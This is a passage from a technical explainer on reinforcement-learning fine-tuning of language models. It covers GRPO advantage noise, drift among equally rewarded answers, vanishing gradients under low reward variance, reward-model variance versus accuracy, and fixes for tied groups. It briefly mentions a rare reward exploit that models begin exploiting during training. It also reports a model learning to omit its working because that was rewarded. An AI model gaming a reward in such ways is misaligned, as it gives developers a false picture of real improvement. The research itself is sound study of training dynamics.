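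When a feature is shared across prompts, its signal adds up over many steps faster than the noise does, so the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of steps. Matching the ratio of a single step at 50% takes about 25 steps at 1%, or 250 at 0.1%. Sixteen steps at 0.1% give a ratio of 2, at which the overall direction is right about 97% of the time. But at the learning rate used for the take-off table, those sixteen steps would raise the frequency only from 0.1% to about 0.1003%. The weak signal therefore limits progress over the whole run, even though noise can also spoil a single step.

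When only one response has the rare feature, the update also reflects that response's other properties. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when a group has one success, the positive part of the GRPO update comes entirely from that response, so its peculiarities aren't averaged out.

This noise can mislead researchers too. The earlier work on unlearnable problems found that their gradients were less similar to one another than those of other problems, and suggested that the model might represent unlearnable problems badly. Chakma and colleagues pointed out that each problem's gradient is an average over its correct responses, and that hard problems have fewer of them. Gradient similarity was 2.33 times as high for easy problems as for unlearnable ones, but only 1.54 times as high when they used equal numbers of correct responses. Part of the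 difference was therefore sampling noise, and the rest remains unexplained.

### Chance and genetic drift

In biology, genetic drift is a change in gene frequency caused by random sampling. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) describes the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation consists entirely of random draws from the previous one. Eventually one variant replaces all the others, even if none has an advantage. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states that a neutral variant holding $k$ of $M$ places takes over with probability $k/M$ and otherwise disappears. A single copy among 1,024 therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance of taking over, and a 37% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

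If a policy makes the offer 0.1% of the time, a batch of 1,024 responses has almost the same chance, 36%, of containing no offers. The consequence is much milder, because the feature stays in the policy's parameters even when it is absent from a batch. Each response in the next batch still has a 0.1% chance of containing an offer.

Chance affects the update through the advantages of the few responses that contain the offer. A lone response with the offer gets a negative advantage about 32% of the time, despite the bonus. The update then makes the offer slightly rarer, so later batches contain fewer examples and the signal weakens further. A run of good luck makes the offer more common and strengthens the signal. Rad and colleagues model these fluctuations as Wright–Fisher noise, which fades as the offer's frequency nears 0% or 100% and shrinks with the square root of the group size.

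In the running example, the fluctuations add a standard deviation of only about 0.001 percentage points over the 1,000 steps that take the offer from 0.1% to about 0.12%. Chance matters more when the whole run supplies few relevant samples, as with a particular method of solving one problem. If the policy uses that method 1% of the time and the problem comes up ten times in training, with eight responses each time, there is a 45% chance that the method never appears. Chakma and colleagues found that this kind of bad luck is common. The earlier work's procedure excluded 218 problems because at least one of five training runs had produced no reward on them, but the model solved 116 of those problems at least once when given 128 attempts.

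Drift also matters more when two features earn the same reward, since no signal opposes it. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a case in which the exact gradient doesn't change a model's style but sampled gradients do. Averaging more samples reduces the change, but later updates start from the new style and don't restore the old one.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares the process to Pólya's urn, in which drawing a ball of one colour leads to adding more of that colour. Even if several correct answers start out equally likely, one will be overrepresented in the sample and become more likely as a result. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) similarly concludes that GRPO drifts among equally rewarded solutions until one or a few remain. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) finds the same loss of diversity in a simplified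 model of REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty. A penalty tied to the reference model would oppose this drift by pulling the policy back towards its starting frequencies.

### A lone response under GRPO

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make a rare feature count for much more, provided that nothing else in the group varies. Suppose one response makes the offer and earns $\delta$, while the other $G-1$ earn 0. The mean is $\delta/G$ and the standard deviation is $\delta\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the lone response's advantage is

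$$\frac{\delta - \delta/G}{\delta\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}$$

In a group of eight, the lone response that earns the bonus gets an advantage of about 2.6, and each of the others gets about $-0.38$. These values are the same for any positive bonus, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the bonus's size. Without the division, a bonus of 0.5 would give the lone response an advantage of 0.44. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the general form, $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ for each of $k$ successes in a group of $G$, and notes that for rewards of 0 and 1, dropping the division cuts the advantage nearly threefold at a group size of eight.

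In the running example, the other responses' scores have a standard deviation of 1, so a lone offer would have an average advantage of only about 0.5. The exception applies mainly when an automatic checker assigns the rewards, or on prompts where a reward model gives all the other responses nearly the same score.

The feature still has to appear in a group to produce any push. A group of eight contains it with probability about $8p$, so the average push is proportional to $p$. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that GRPO's expected signal for correctness shrinks linearly as success becomes rare. The signal would shrink more slowly in very large groups. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that with the true mean and standard deviation, the gradient has a factor of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Combined with the second factor from the logit, this makes the exponent in the law of motion 3/2 instead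 of 2, as Rad and colleagues find for a perfect checker. Take-off times then grow as $1/\sqrt{p_0}$.

When the success rate $p$ is 1%, a group of eight is far too small to give a correct response the right normalized advantage. The value should be $\sqrt{0.99/0.01}$, or about 9.9, but it can be at most 2.6. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* describes this as a severe underestimate on very hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates that achieving 95% of the large-group gradient takes 11 responses at a success rate of 50%, 36 at 10% and 69 at 5%. Its approximate formula gives about 250 at 1%, and the true requirement is higher.

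Dividing by the standard deviation still helps with hard problems. The same paper simulated 6,000 problems, each with its own logit and a starting difficulty taken from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the average success rate on the hardest quarter was 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. Rewards of 0 and 1 never have a standard deviation above 0.5, so the division at least doubles every advantage. If the learning rates were equal, some of the gap would come from taking larger steps on all problems.

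### Larger groups, more prompts and more steps

The table compares three ways to use four times as many samples when the offer's frequency is 1%. The ratios include the correction for group centring, and the last column gives the expected change in the logit relative to the original step.

| Sampling | Responses with the offer | Mixed groups | Signal-to-noise ratio | Expected change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
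| One step, 128 prompts, groups of 8 | 10 | 10 of 128 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Four times as many prompts | 41 | 40 of 512 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Groups of 32 | 41 | 35 of 128 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Four steps | 41 | 40 of 512 | 3.0 | 4 |

More prompts, larger groups and more steps all double the ratio, because they supply the same number of offers. Larger groups also raise the share of mixed groups from 7.7% to 27%, but this adds little for a feature shared across prompts. More prompts or larger groups make each step more reliable without making it much longer. Only more steps move the policy further, and each step moves it a little more than the last as the offer becomes more common.

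A higher learning rate would also move the policy further, but with more variance from chance. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) shows that selection is proportional to the learning rate, while the variance from chance is proportional to its square. Doubling the learning rate therefore covers the same distance in half the steps but doubles the accumulated variance. Doubling the batch size as well would cancel the increase.

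When a feature is tied to one prompt, such as the solution to a hard problem, samples from other prompts may not help much. Larger groups help because, if each response has probability $p$ of showing the feature, the chance of seeing it at least once in $G$ responses is $1-(1-p)^G$. When $p$ is 1%, that chance is 7.7% with eight responses, 15% with sixteen and 47% with sixty-four. The same formula applies to a rare exploit that works only on certain prompts, which may help explain evidence that exploitation starts earlier when more responses are sampled per prompt.

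## Does a wider spread of rewards make a model learn faster?

When all the responses to a prompt score about the same, their advantages are small and the policy barely changes. The usual measure of how far scores differ is the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's reward and the mean reward for that prompt. It also equals half the average squared gap between two independently sampled responses:

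$$\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y) - R(x,y'))^2\big]$$

This differs from the variance of the gradient estimate, which is sampling noise and shrinks with more samples.

The covariance rule gives a first estimate of how much the spread matters. If each update again multiplies a response's probability by $1 + \eta A$, the average reward rises by $\eta\,\mathrm{Var}(R)$. Now let $R^*$ be the true reward, meaning how good a response is by the designers' own standards. Its average changes by

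$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[R^*] = \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, R^*) = \eta\,\rho\,\sigma\,\sigma^*$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two rewards on the prompt, and $\sigma$ and $\sigma^*$ are their standard deviations. A wider spread speeds up both gains, but the true gain also depends on $\rho$. In the running example, raising the bonus for a closing offer from 0.5 to 5 would increase the reward variance from about 1.06 to 7.25 when half of the responses make the offer, and the answers would be no better for it.

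### A ceiling on the gradient

The formulas above ignore the fact that all responses share the same parameters. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a result that allows for this. For rewards between $-1$ and 1, the gradient of the expected reward on a prompt satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R]\| \le 6\,L\,M\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

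Here $L$ is the length of the response in tokens, and $M$ measures how strongly the parameters can change the model's logits. Lowering $\sigma$ by a factor of 1,000 lowers the upper bound on the gradient by a factor of 100. The average reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the gradient is tiny when $\sigma$ is tiny, even if every likely response is bad.

The result depends on softmax, the function that turns a language model's logits into probabilities. The policy gradient is a covariance between the reward and the gradient of the log-probability, so its size cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. Softmax limits the standard deviation of the log-probability gradient. When a token's own logit rises, its log-probability rises at a rate of 1 minus its probability. When another token's logit rises, it falls at a rate equal to that other token's probability. Neither rate can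 exceed 1, so the policy gradient must be small when the spread in reward is very small.

With other kinds of policy, the gradient can stay the same size as the spread of rewards shrinks. For example, suppose a policy samples a number from a bell curve centred on $\theta$, and the reward is that number. The average reward is $\theta$, so its gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 1 however narrow the curve is. The log-probability gradients grow as the curve narrows, which exactly offsets the smaller spread of rewards.

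*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) applies the covariance argument directly to get an upper bound proportional to $\sigma$, which is tighter than one proportional to $\sigma^{2/3}$ when $\sigma$ is small.

Adam rescales updates using the gradient of the whole batch, so it doesn't change how much each prompt contributes relative to the others. If one prompt contributes a hundredth as much as another before the rescaling, it still does afterwards. Adam can therefore undo a compression of the rewards that affects all prompts equally, but not one that affects only some of them.

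PPO has nearly the same ceiling:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J_{\text{PPO}}\| \le 6\,L\,M\left(\sigma^{2/3} + \tfrac{2}{\kappa}\,\mathrm{TV}\right)$$

Here $\kappa$ is the clipping range, and TV is the total variation distance between the current policy and the one that generated the batch. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. It is zero at the start of each PPO iteration and usually stays small, so PPO also gets almost no gradient from a prompt whose rewards vary little.

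Unlike policy-gradient fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the model to sample a correct response before learning from it. It raises the log-probability of a correct response given in the training data, so the gradient can be large even for an answer the model would almost never give.

### Prompts on which training stalls

Razin and colleagues looked for prompts with little reward spread in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many prompts had almost no spread although their average reward was low. In one of these, NarrativeQA, the task is to answer questions about a passage. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead, and these continuations all earned about the same low score.

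On NarrativeQA, the initial standard deviation of a prompt's rewards correlated at 0.48 with how much its average reward changed after PPO training, but at only 0.05 after supervised fine-tuning. On IMDB, a dataset of film reviews, both correlations were 0.72, because most low-spread prompts already had high rewards that needed little change. PPO also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets with more low-spread prompts.

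Poor exploration could also explain these results, since a policy that never samples a good answer cannot reinforce one. To rule this out, the same team used classification tasks with few enough possible answers to compute the exact gradient. They taught a model several random labels for each example, then rewarded one label with 1 and every other label with $-1$. For some examples, the rewarded label was not one the model had learned, so nearly all of its answers earned $-1$. Reinforcement learning failed to learn these examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients and Adam, while supervised fine-tuning learned them quickly. This happened with a simple network on handwritten digits, a larger one on photographs and a small language model on pairs of sentences.

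In a simplified linear setting, they proved that reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to $1/\sigma^2$, while supervised fine-tuning needs only about $\ln(1/\sigma)$. If rewards are 1 and $-1$ and the success rate is $p$, the reward variance $\sigma^2$ is $4p(1-p)$. When correct answers are rare, the time reinforcement learning needs therefore grows at least in proportion to $1/p$, much as the take-off times for a rare feature grew as $1/p$.

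Common adjustments to PPO didn't help on NarrativeQA. With default settings, PPO reached an average training reward of 0.101. The best results were 0.053 with a higher learning rate, 0.077 with a higher sampling temperature, and 0.080 with a bonus for varied output. More varied output helps little when nearly all the alternatives are also bad. Supervised fine-tuning before PPO raised the average training reward to 0.537.

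After a brief supervised phase with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the labelled examples, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after the full phase. Part of that reward came from the supervised phase, but PPO's contribution also became roughly 5 to 18 times larger. The policy now produced some good answers among the bad ones, so PPO had differences in reward to learn from.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

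Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. In 2025, Razin and colleagues proved three theorems about these gaps.

The first gives a minimum training time. For the average reward on a prompt to rise by a fixed amount, training must last at least

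$$t \ge C\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid x)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The factor $C$ depends on the desired gain, the KL coefficient, the maximum response length and how strongly the parameters affect the logits. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the training reward, because a policy that has hardly moved cannot have improved much by any standard. A small initial gradient would not be enough to prove this, since the gradient could grow quickly once training began. The proof shows that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, which prevents such growth.

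A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum only tenfold, but the actual time can grow much faster. If every response has its own logit, the exponent becomes $-1/2$. For a rare feature with a fixed bonus, the take-off time from the previous section is proportional to $1/\mathrm{Var}(R)$.

The second theorem compares accurate and inaccurate reward models. Here is a small example with three equally likely responses.

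| Response | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.501 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.502 | 1 |

Model A ranks all three pairs correctly, while model B gets one of them wrong. By the covariance formula, the true reward initially rises 450 times as fast under model B as under model A.

Razin and colleagues prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which a given increase in true reward takes arbitrarily long. With an almost completely inaccurate one, which ranks a single good response $y$ first and misorders the rest, the time needed is at most proportional to $1/\pi(y \mid x)$. This bound can still be very long, since a particular response of several hundred tokens may have a probability far below one in a billion, so it has little practical value. They also show that at almost any level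 of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others.

According to the third theorem, the best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose responses A and B are both good, but one reward model rewards only A and the other only B. A policy that often writes A and almost never writes B gets a wide spread of scores from the first reward model and almost no spread from the second. If its probability of writing B is at most $1/T^2$, training with the second reward model takes time at least proportional to $T$, while training with the first takes a time that doesn't depend on $T$. The reverse holds for a policy that often writes B and almost never writes A, even if both policies start with the same average true reward.

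All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitesimally small steps. The second and third also assume a tabular policy, in which every response has its own logit, so training on one response doesn't generalize to similar ones. The first applies to ordinary language models, but it would weaken if the logits became much more sensitive to the parameters during training.

The reward model's accuracy matters more when no training takes place, as in best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking affects which response it keeps, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

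### The Pythia experiments

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO and two responses per prompt. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy's own responses and how many came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models.

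A sixth reward model used the true reward with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts. This preserved every ranking but removed nearly all of the spread on those prompts.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
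| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect accuracy, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

To make the variances comparable, they divided each model's scores by the standard deviation of those scores across 5,000 responses, ten to each of 500 prompts. This sets the total variance to 1, so each figure in the table is roughly the share of variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which RLOO's baseline removes.

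After one epoch, which covers half of the training prompts in the software used, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The perfectly accurate reward model, which had a reward variance of 0.111, raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward more than training on the true reward directly, but with learned reward models the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall if training continued.

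The correlation of 0.98 is partly built in, because the same change in the policy produces a larger measured gain when the reward model spreads its scores more widely. The correlation of 0.83 is more informative, but it comes from only six reward models. In the five trained ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses fell together, so only the artificial sixth model separates the two explanations.

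The link to true reward was also much weaker in the repeat experiments with the smaller Pythia-1B. The last column of this table uses the average of variance and accuracy as the predictor.

| Experiment | Variance and training gain | Variance and true gain | Variance plus accuracy and true gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalization | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
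| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, starting policy fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The combined measure usually did better, as expected from the formula with $\rho$ and $\sigma$. In the last row, the five trained reward models had similar variances, from 0.685 to 0.755, so differences in variance could explain little.

The different normalization in the third row gave every reward model the same average variance at the start of training. The first theorem then gives the same minimum time for all of them, yet the original variance predicted the training gain just as well as before. This is probably because Adam cancels most of the effect of multiplying all rewards by a constant. Razin and colleagues tried such scaling in preliminary tests, and it didn't change the trends. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a model learns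 more slowly when the reward model barely separates responses on many prompts than that any increase in variance speeds up learning.

### A wide spread with little true gain

Another set of experiments used four publicly available reward models. These are the results for Pythia-1B.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance | Gain in training reward | Gain in true reward |
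| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 70.0% | 0.405 | 0.322 | 0.176 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 70.0% | 0.528 | 0.272 | 0.148 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 70.5% | 0.544 | 0.457 | 0.173 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 63.9% | 0.549 | 0.474 | 0.108 |

RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model with the widest spread, produced the largest gain in training reward but the smallest gain in true reward. The reward model with the narrowest spread produced the largest true gain. For all six starting policies, RM-Gemma-2B had the widest spread and the largest training gain, but never the largest true gain. It was also the least accurate on each policy's own responses, so much of its spread probably reflected something other than response quality.

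The best reward model to train with differed between policies, as the third theorem predicts. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was best for a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, even though it scored 74.5 on the RewardBench accuracy benchmark, compared with 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was best for four of the other policies, although all four reward models were nearly tied on one of those policies.

### Spread under GRPO

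GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation changes the simple formula for the true gain. In a large group, the formula becomes

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[R^*] = \eta\,\rho\,\sigma^*$$

With two responses per prompt, GRPO's advantages depend only on which response scored higher, not on how far apart the scores are, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. The perfectly accurate reward model from the Pythia experiment would then train the policy almost exactly as the true reward does, apart from the effects of the KL penalty and the small constant that GRPO adds to the denominator.

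Razin and colleagues used GRPO to repeat only their experiments with public reward models. On Pythia-1B, the reward model with the narrowest spread again produced the largest gain in true reward, 0.131, compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. RM-Gemma-2B still had the largest gain in training reward on all three policies tested. This also fits the formula, because the training gain under GRPO is $\eta\sigma$, which still grows with the spread.

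*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives a direct example of the cancellation. It trained language-model agents with an added reward for correct predictions and varied the weight on that reward tenfold. The size of the advantages showed no trend with the weight, and training collapsed at every weight.

When good responses are rare, the narrow spread of rewards can limit learning even after dividing by the standard deviation. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies right-or-wrong rewards in a simplified model where each problem has one correct response. There, the gradient is at most proportional to the variance of the rewards without the division, and to their standard deviation with it. When the success rate falls from 50% to 1%, this upper limit shrinks by a factor of about 25 without the division and about 5 with it.

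Ge and colleagues also prove that the objective curves less on low-variance prompts, so larger steps are safe there, and the division provides them. In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, the division made no difference for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, the model trained with it scored about 3 percentage points higher on easy problems and 7 points higher on hard ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model that already solved most of its training problems, the methods performed equally well, because the few problems still producing a signal were similar to one another.

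Larger steps help only if differences in score reflect real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true usefulness plus noise. When the responses to a prompt are about equally good, most of the spread is noise, and dividing by the standard deviation amplifies it. Dropping this division improved both quality and diversity with a learned reward model, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards.

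Two other methods also suggest that the raw spread is not always needed. *GOPO* (2026) replaces the sizes of rewards with their ranks within the group. In a summarization test with Qwen3-8B, it reached GRPO's final validation reward in fewer steps. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) narrows the spread by smoothing scores across responses that the reward model represents similarly, and reports more stable training. If smoothing removes mostly noise, it lowers $\sigma$ but raises $\rho$, and under GRPO only $\rho$ affects the true gain.

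Comparisons between prompts support the original result more clearly. In the RAGEN-2 experiments, Wang and colleagues sorted an agent's training prompts into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the task reward grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed about the same. Those terms therefore dominated the updates from low-variance prompts, and the agent's reasoning drifted towards templates that looked varied but had little to do with the prompt. Training only on the highest-variance prompts improved performance in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) similarly treats reward variance as a sign of which prompts a model can learn from.

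### When a narrower spread teaches faster

The first theorem uses the variance at the start of training, but the variance can collapse later. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same Princeton group, shows that a reward with less initial variance can therefore lead to faster learning.

In their example, the best response earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn $-1$. If the policy starts with a 1% chance of the best response and a 10% chance of the mediocre one, the reward variance is about 0.32. As in Mei and Osband's simulation, the policy can settle on the more common, mediocre response. Almost every sample then earns 0.8, and the gradient nearly disappears.

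Now suppose a faulty reward model gives the mediocre response $-1$ as well. The initial variance falls to about 0.04, but probability moves directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this error saves can be arbitrarily large if the best response starts out rare enough. The proof assumes that gradients are exact and that the responses share no features. If the best and mediocre responses are similar, raising the probability of one can also raise the other's, and training need not stall at the mediocre response.

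In a practical test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained with GRPO to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a full point only for satisfying both. When the model started out much better at one constraint, half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When it started out satisfying the two constraints about equally often, both rewards tended to work. In some cases half points succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so how often the model initially satisfies each constraint doesn't alone determine which reward is better.

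Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models with 13 different reward models each, to see whether a better measure of accuracy could predict the true gain. Their measure doesn't count a ranking mistake if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average, since training would push those responses down anyway. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

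## What can be learned when all responses to a prompt score the same?

A group in which every response earns the same total reward adds nothing to the policy gradient, because every advantage is zero. It is easy to confuse such a zero-variance group with a group whose members all share a feature but earn different rewards. With the closing offer as the feature, there are four possibilities:

| | Some responses make the offer | Every response makes the offer |
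| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards differ | The offer can gain or lose credit | Only other features can gain or lose credit |
| Rewards are equal | No credit for anything | No credit for anything |

An automatic checker often gives the same reward to responses that differ. If eight answers are all correct and only four make the offer, all eight earn 1, so the offer gets no credit.

A developer can count tied groups from the rewards alone, but has to read the responses to find features they share. Even if a run has no tied groups, training may not change a habit that appears in every response.

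### How often groups tie

*EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of a standard GRPO run on MATH competition problems, with eight responses per problem. Of 16,882 training steps, 9,922 (58.8%) had no reward variance. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. The steps without variance used more than 46 million tokens. A "step" here is probably one group of eight responses rather than a large batch, because the average response would then be about 580 tokens, which is a plausible length.

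The share of prompts whose responses all score the same can rise even as the model improves, because some mixed groups become all-correct while some all-wrong groups become mixed. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept growing during training.

A tied group can still affect the model if the objective includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 MATH problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had answered correctly in either all or none of 512 attempts. When GRPO trained the model on only these problems, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update, even with a coefficient of 0.001. In an ordinary run, where other groups have already moved the policy, the KL term on tied groups therefore pulls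 it back slightly towards the reference model.

Ties also give hard problems fewer chances to contribute to training. Chakma and colleagues counted the steps per run on which a prompt's eight rewards were not all equal. The average was 2.14 for problems labeled unlearnable in earlier work, 3.13 for the learnable group and 5.26 for the easy group.

This explains only part of the slow learning. The unlearnable group had 68% as many contributing steps as the learnable group, but its reward rose only 38% as fast. None of the 156 prompts in this analysis tied at every step of all five runs, and 35 of them contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly. GRPO's division by the standard deviation didn't slow their improvement either, since it enlarged their advantages by about 17% more than those of easy prompts. The correct responses to these problems may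 have been poor examples to learn from, but Chakma and colleagues couldn't check because they had not stored the responses.

### Discarding tied groups

Some proposed remedies create a comparison between better and worse responses, while others only use computation more efficiently. *DAPO* proposes the best-known remedy, dynamic sampling, which discards every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, then samples new prompts until the batch is full of mixed groups.

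Dynamic sampling keeps the number of useful groups constant, so the gradient estimate doesn't get noisier as ties become more common. It avoids computing gradients for tied groups but requires more sampling. At the tie rate in Yu and colleagues' run, the program would have to generate about 2.4 groups for each one it kept. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, because a few very long responses usually determine how long generation takes. When Yu and colleagues added dynamic sampling after their other changes, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 42 to 50.

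Dynamic sampling discards prompts whose responses all score the same, so the policy still learns nothing from them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, since very hard and very easy ones usually produce ties. Its method draws more responses to the same hard prompt, which can break the tie if the policy sometimes succeeds.

A comparison found this way can also teach the model something harmful. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* describes training a separate copy of the model on each of ten hard problems. On three of them, the reward stayed at zero throughout, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark ended between 62.8% and 64.0%, compared with 64.0% before training. Another test used a geometry problem that the model sometimes got right by stating the answer without any working. Training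 on that problem taught the model to leave out its working, because that was what distinguished the rewarded responses. The average response fell from 511 tokens to 46 within 58 steps, and MATH-500 accuracy fell from 65.0% to 48.4%.

Dynamic sampling doesn't help with a habit that appears in every response to every prompt, because the responses in the groups it keeps all have the habit too.

### Baselines from outside the group

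Another approach keeps the tied groups but compares their rewards with a baseline $b$ from somewhere else. If $\bar R$ is the group's mean reward, the advantage of response $i$ splits into two parts:

$$R_i - b = (R_i - \bar R) + (\bar R - b)$$

In a tied group, $R_i - \bar R$ is zero, so every response has the same advantage, $\bar R - b$. This advantage is no longer zero, but it doesn't favour any response in the group over another.

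The split also shows how much these methods can add. If the baseline is independent of the sampled responses, the $\bar R - b$ part supplies only the $1/G$ of the expected gradient that is lost by subtracting the group mean, which is one eighth for groups of eight. It reinforces responses in groups that scored better than usual and discourages responses in groups that scored worse. If the policy always fails on a prompt, no group scores better than usual, so this part also averages to zero.

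Chang and colleagues take their outside baseline from past rewards on similar prompts. Their method, BV-Blend, mixes the historical mean and variance with the current group's, and gives the history more weight when its estimate is more precise. Suppose similar prompts had a past success rate of 0.6, which implies a variance of 0.24, and the history gets a weight of one half. If all eight answers in a group are correct, the baseline is 0.8 and the scale is $\sqrt{0.12}$, or about 0.35, so each answer gets an advantage of $+0.58$. If all eight are wrong, each gets $-0.87$.

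BV-Blend raised the average score on six mathematics tests to 51.7, from 45.5 with GRPO. But the experiments don't show that tied groups produced the gain, because the method also changes the baseline and scale of mixed groups. A fixed half-and-half blend also gives tied groups non-zero advantages, and it scored 43.7, worse than GRPO. Chang and colleagues report that more prompts had an "effective signal" under BV-Blend, but they counted any prompt whose scale was above zero. A tied group meets that condition even if the policy could never have produced a different score.

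*COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares each prompt's mean reward with the batch mean to compute a cross-prompt advantage, which is the same for every response to that prompt. It blends this with the usual within-group advantage and gives the cross-prompt part more weight when more of the final answers in a group agree.

Han and colleagues argue that hard prompts can keep contributing to the gradient when the baseline is the batch mean, because easy prompts raise that mean and give all-wrong groups negative advantages. They also say that rewards on different prompts are not directly comparable, and that the baseline doesn't change the expected direction of the update. The first and third claims can both be true, but then the extra gradient on a prompt the policy always fails is noise.

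The cancellation isn't exact because the blend depends on how much the sampled answers agree. If the policy nearly always gives the same wrong answer, the method can push the policy away from it, but the group still contains no evidence about which other answer would be better.

Neither method credits a closing offer that every response makes. Suppose half of the past responses to a prompt made the offer and all current ones do. The historical mean then includes only half of the 0.5 bonus for the offer, so every current response gets an extra $+0.25$ of advantage. The history includes rewards from responses without the offer, but the update adjusts only the current responses and gives them all the same extra amount.

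### Extra rewards that break ties

A training program can also score something besides the final answer. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this in two stages, one mainly for problems the model rarely solves and one for answers that are already correct.

In the first stage, if fewer than half of eight responses solve a problem, the model tries again with a prompt that breaks it into sub-questions. A checker has the answers to the sub-questions, which the model isn't given. Half of the reward depends on how many sub-questions a response answers correctly before its first mistake, and the other half is given only if every answer is right. With four sub-questions, a response that gets the first two right and then fails scores 0.25, while one that gets only the first right scores 0.125. The two would otherwise have tied, but now the one that made more progress scores higher. If all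 eight responses fail at the same point, they still tie.

Trained on one collection of problems, the model averaged 65.9% on four benchmarks after this stage. Ordinary GRPO, with the same training budget as both stages combined, averaged 55.8%. A version that kept the sampling procedure but dropped the sub-question rewards reached only 56.9%.

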